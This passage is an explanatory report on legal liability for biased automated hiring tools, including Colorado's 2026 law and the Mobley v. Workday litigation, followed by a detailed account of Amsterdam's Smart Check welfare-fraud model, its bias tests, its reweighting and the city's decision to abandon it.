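Under a law that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026, applicants can sue an AI system's developer, its deployer or both over decisions made from 1 January 2027. They sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and the court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.

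Suppose a court awards a group of rejected women $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, because it trained the screener on biased ratings, and the chain 30% at fault, because nobody checked the results. The developer would owe $70,000 and the chain $30,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the women may collect only $30,000, because the new law doesn't let them claim the whole amount from either defendant, though other Colorado law might.

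If the chain had instead used the screener to decide whom to dismiss, and the developer had never offered it for that purpose, the developer would owe nothing under this section. This gives developers a reason to write clear instructions, but also to define the intended use as narrowly as possible while their sales staff hint at wider uses. However, the list includes "advertised" and "marketed", so a hint in a brochure could count against them.

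The law also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Without that rule, a large software company could make every small employer promise to cover its damages. The law makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents but whose customer used the system for another purpose. Both sides may still buy insurance, so a careless company could pay higher premiums instead of damages.

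Since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Colorado's law has a similar provision.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on a developer's liability began before either of these laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, which thousands of employers use, and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

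His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that claim proceed. She cited the number of rejections and their timing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application, which made it plausible that software was rejecting him automatically. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

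Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. Judge Lin agreed that it wasn't an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026 she went further under California law, ruling that Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). She also let applicants from other states use California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

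These rulings decide what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective claim about age, a step with a "low bar" according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue separately, and few would pay a lawyer to do that over one lost job.

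According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions. It argues that each employer chose which features to switch on, and that most of the 15,000 people in the case have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

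That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail wherever people send them. If a feature cut older applicants' success rate from 5% to 4%, the impact ratio would be 0.8, but their rejection rate would rise only from 95% to 96%, a difference nobody could see by reading the plaintiffs' statements.

Workday's argument about evidence is stronger. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. This isn't entirely the plaintiffs' fault. When they asked for applicants' data, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers. Some of those customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Splitting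 responsibility between a vendor and its customers can therefore make it harder to obtain evidence as well as to assign blame.

Private cases like this one matter more than they used to. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, as Mills reports. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse that ruling at the end of the case.

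*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a newer lawsuit filed in January 2026, does not require proof of bias. It alleges that Eightfold, another developer, built profiles and scores of applicants without proper disclosure. If consumer-reporting law covers those scores, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute them, much as they can with a credit report.

### Does an assessment protect a company in court?

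An assessment can help either side in a US disparate-impact case about race or sex. The applicants first have to show that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes their group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the applicants still win if the employer refused an alternative that served its needs with less disparity.

A careful assessment supports the employer's defence by showing why the screener measures something the job requires. But the same file could also lose the employer the case. Suppose it shows that the chain tested two versions of the screener that predicted performance equally well, one with an impact ratio of 0.70 and the other with 0.85, and chose the first because it was cheaper to install. The applicants' lawyer could rely on that record, with little need for an expert witness.

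California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make this explicit. A court may consider an employer's bias testing or lack of it, including how good and how recent the tests were, their results, and how the employer responded. In Connecticut, the state's human rights commission may give a company credit for testing but doesn't have to. Colorado's 2024 act gave a more automatic benefit to companies that followed it, but that benefit ended with the act.

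Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer that finds a problem before using a screener has much more freedom to fix it than one that finds out after ranking real applicants. In that case, New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the court also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

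Many companies would prefer that nobody outside saw the findings, and after *Mobley* they can see how attorney-client privilege could keep them confidential. The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. In May 2026 the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused because all three were protected by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the tests was legal advice, and the company hadn't sent the results to a regulator. Judge Lin upheld the decision in June.

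Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" mentioning that it tests for bias, but Judge Beeler ruled that this did not waive the privilege, Maatman and colleagues report. A company may therefore advertise its testing and keep the results secret, though it would risk losing that secrecy if it told the court that the tests had found no bias. The plaintiffs did get Workday's own federal workforce reports, because the company uses the same tools on its own applicants, but these reports cover only employees, not rejected applicants.

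The law firm Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, calls the ruling a roadmap. In *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, it advises companies to have counsel choose the test data and methods from the start, and to keep this testing separate from any done to comply with regulations. The advice is sound for a defendant but worrying for everyone else, because a company could run a thorough test for its lawyers and a weaker one for the public.

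Secrecy also makes it harder for engineers inside the company to learn from the tests. Workday limited access to people who needed the tests for legal advice, though its lawyers can still tell the engineers to change something. This is close to what Selbst described when he expected fear of liability to distort assessments. Secrecy also undermines his more hopeful argument, because regulators can't learn from documents that stay with a company's lawyers.

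The privilege wouldn't cover an audit that New York makes an employer publish, or an assessment that a hospital must send to a European regulator. Judge Beeler's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on how Workday had set up its tests.

US lending law has a better rule. Since 1996, a lender that tests itself for discrimination has been able to keep the results out of court, but only if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. It loses this protection if it uses the results in its own defence. The rule covers tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of pretend borrowers to a branch, but not analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring could protect the supermarket's test with 400 pairs of CVs, as long as the chain fixed any problems it found. Applicants could still demand the chain's real selection rates, which are better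 evidence of what happened to them.

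## What happened when Amsterdam applied these safeguards to welfare fraud?

Amsterdam put one system through most of the checks described so far. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate for errors and fraud. The city wrote impact assessments, hired consultants, asked welfare recipients for advice, chose a fairness measure, tested for bias and corrected some of what it found. It abandoned the model after a live trial.

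Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Over six years the national government, which used an algorithm to build risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam stopped using a welfare fraud model that journalists found was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch.

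Lighthouse Reports, which had investigated Rotterdam, asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, sending back only totals, according to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The reporters published their findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They had to trust the city's figures, and city staff couldn't exactly reproduce some of their earlier results, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

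### The model and its training data

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article. The Smart Check algorithm would take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a real problem. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the main aim was to prevent debt, because people who receive too much in benefits have to pay back the excess.

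The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to the score.

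The training data were weaker than the design. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model therefore learned mostly from people someone had already found suspicious, but it would have to assess everyone. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

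### Experts approved and welfare recipients objected

*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry for Smart Check, lists a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment, IAMA. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the experiment. City staff presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. At that rate, 1,600 applications would include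 about 48 fraudulent ones.

The council also objected to some of the variables, including year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care over personal data, but they did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that he doubted the whole council would ever have supported it. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, largely confirmed this, saying, "We distrusted it from the start."

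### Choosing a fairness measure

The city had to decide what an unfair result would look like, and the answer depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
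| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so every group should carry the same share of that burden. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

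This is a reasonable choice, but it isn't the same as treating honest applicants equally, which the false positive rate in the third row measures. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the Dutch figure, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% of honest Dutch ones. The difference matters much less when few people deserve investigation. If only 4% of Dutch and 6% of non-Dutch applicants did, the false positive rates would be 14.3% and 14.6%. The city's measure therefore suited live applications better than it suited the test data.

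Officials made this choice, but neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center names the person responsible. The elected city council can't have made it, because it learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, complained that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thinks a checklist can't settle political questions such as "What is bias?"

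### The first bias test and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

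The analysts also ran the same test on the caseworkers, which is unusual. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Without that comparison, the city might have assumed that the existing process was fair.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training, a method called reweighting. In an invented example, the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 100 others, 60 of them with that label. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 such cases. The weights for people without the label go the other way, so each group still adds up to 100. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions. The model is never given anyone's nationality, but reweighting makes facts correlated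 with nationality less useful for predicting the label.

This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities on past applications, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the model became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents compared with other applicants. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because it hadn't included parenthood in its bias analysis. The differences between groups in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, which is the kind of conflict between measures that the algebra predicts.

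Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a correction for migrants overall might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. Each smaller group would be harder to test. He thought the city was treating fairness as something it could engineer.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. When it flagged one, an employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

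The direction of the bias reversed:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed to outperform the caseworkers. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators but sent more, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' flags. Lighthouse Reports describes the increase without giving the overall share flagged. As a hypothetical example, if caseworkers flagged 70 of every 1,000 applicants, the model flagged 100, and half of all flags were wrong, the model would put 50 people through a needless investigation instead of 35.

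According to Openresearch.amsterdam, however, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with more flags and an unchanged success rate. Lighthouse Reports' account is probably more accurate, because it used counts of the pilot's results, whereas the city's summary gives no figures.

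The city has a better case on bias. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide, 22%, about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the percentage gap would be about the same, but chance would produce one at least that wide only about 4% of the time. So whether 1,600 applications were enough to establish the bias depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Either way, the pilot gave the city no grounds for telling applicants the model was fair.

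### Why the repair didn't last

Reweighting makes groups look alike in the data the engineers have, but the model can still become biased when different people apply. Suppose the reweighted model relies less on how many addresses people have had and more on whether they have claimed benefits before. In the old data, it flags 20% of honest applicants in both the Dutch and non-Dutch groups. Then a temporary employer lays off staff, and many Dutch citizens who claimed benefits a few years ago apply again. The model now flags 28% of honest Dutch applicants but still 20% of the others, so it has become biased against Dutch people even though nobody has changed it.

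Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether something like this happened in Amsterdam, and other explanations are possible. One is that the people in the training data differed from ordinary applicants. A model trained on a group in which more than half deserve investigation will tend to overestimate risk in a group where few do. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for this reason. Raising it would have been an easy way to reduce flags, but it might not have removed the difference between groups.

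The labels are another possible cause. Reweighting changes how much a past judgement counts but doesn't correct it if it was wrong. During the pilot, employees again decided which flags were mistaken, so some of the measured bias may have come from their judgements. The pattern of bias in the pilot matched the caseworkers' earlier one, though that could be a coincidence.

A longer trial in which the model's scores had no effect on applicants might have exposed the problem without anyone facing a needless investigation. The city could have compared the scores with caseworkers' decisions for a year and asked staff to check a random sample of the applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged.

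### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown a need great enough to justify the risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and improving the model for perhaps another 12 months.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, sided with the critics. In late November he announced that he was stopping the pilot because the city couldn't be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council discussed the evaluation early in 2024, held a technical session in March and, on 17 April, agreed with his decision.

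The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true cost is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. If the model had saved €2.4 million a year, as forecast, it would have paid for itself in about three months, which helps explain why officials persisted. IJmker pointed out that the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

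### Did the safeguards work?

The bias tests and the pilot worked. The city found the first bias before the model had affected anyone, and the second within months, after fewer than 1,600 applications. In the childcare benefits scandal, the harm built up over six years. Groot Wassink also enforced the condition that the project must not discriminate, against the wishes of the team that had built the model. Many of the organisations in earlier sections carried on after they found a problem.

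In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council asked the city to stop the Smart Check project. Its main objection was to screening every applicant to catch a few, which would apply even to a perfectly fair model. Officials deleted variables, the part of the advice that engineers could act on, and overruled the rest. If the pilot's results had been good, the city would probably still be using Smart Check against the council's advice.

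This problem should have come up in the IAMA discussion, but a public body can complete that discussion without persuading the people affected. De Zwart told reporters that the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

The city's own accounts are more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* includes Smart Check as an example of how officials have involved residents, and the website's longer account credits participation with a "crucial role" in development. That is a fair description of how the model's variables were chosen, but it is misleading about whether the project should exist, because the people consulted had said no. De Koning may be right that they would have rejected any version, but their answer is still relevant. As in San José, residents' recorded concerns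 did less to change the city's course than a later embarrassment, in this case the pilot's results.

The testing worked, but the consultation mostly failed. The city could have put the Participation Council's objection to a vote of the elected council in 2022. Elected members might still have approved the pilot, but they would have had to explain publicly why its benefits outweighed the intrusion.

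Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complains instead that stopping wasn't neutral. The city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch citizens. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. These are good reasons to correct the caseworkers' bias, but weak ones for keeping a model that showed the same pattern and sent more people to investigators. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group has always said so. She would rather the city address low benefits, constant paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

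Outside groups disagree about whether any such model is acceptable. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, one of which is that the system doesn't use characteristics such as sex. Smart Check met that condition but still treated men and women differently. Amnesty International thinks public bodies shouldn't use AI for decisions like these at all.

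### After Smart Check

On 24 January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city's published decision, cites an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly. The city's executive had proposed the abolition about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, but the decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two events were connected.

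A successor council followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive appoints its six to 12 members. Former members of the old council can't join, which the city explains as a term limit. The new council normally has six weeks to answer a request for advice. The executive must explicitly consider advice that arrives on time but doesn't have to follow it, so it could overrule a similar objection again.

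The city has been slower to deal with bias among its caseworkers. By June 2025 it had postponed a promised report on the subject several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city can't prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. A second employee already checks each decision. Groot Wassink also planned a trial of random checks, in addition to the checks staff make when something looks suspicious. This is sensible because random checks show how often people whom nobody suspected have made mistakes, which the Smart Check training data could not show.

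Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use since September 2023. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city does use software to pick out requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. It has done so since July 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. That tool could also treat groups unequally, but applicants it overlooks presumably face a slower decision rather than a fraud investigation.
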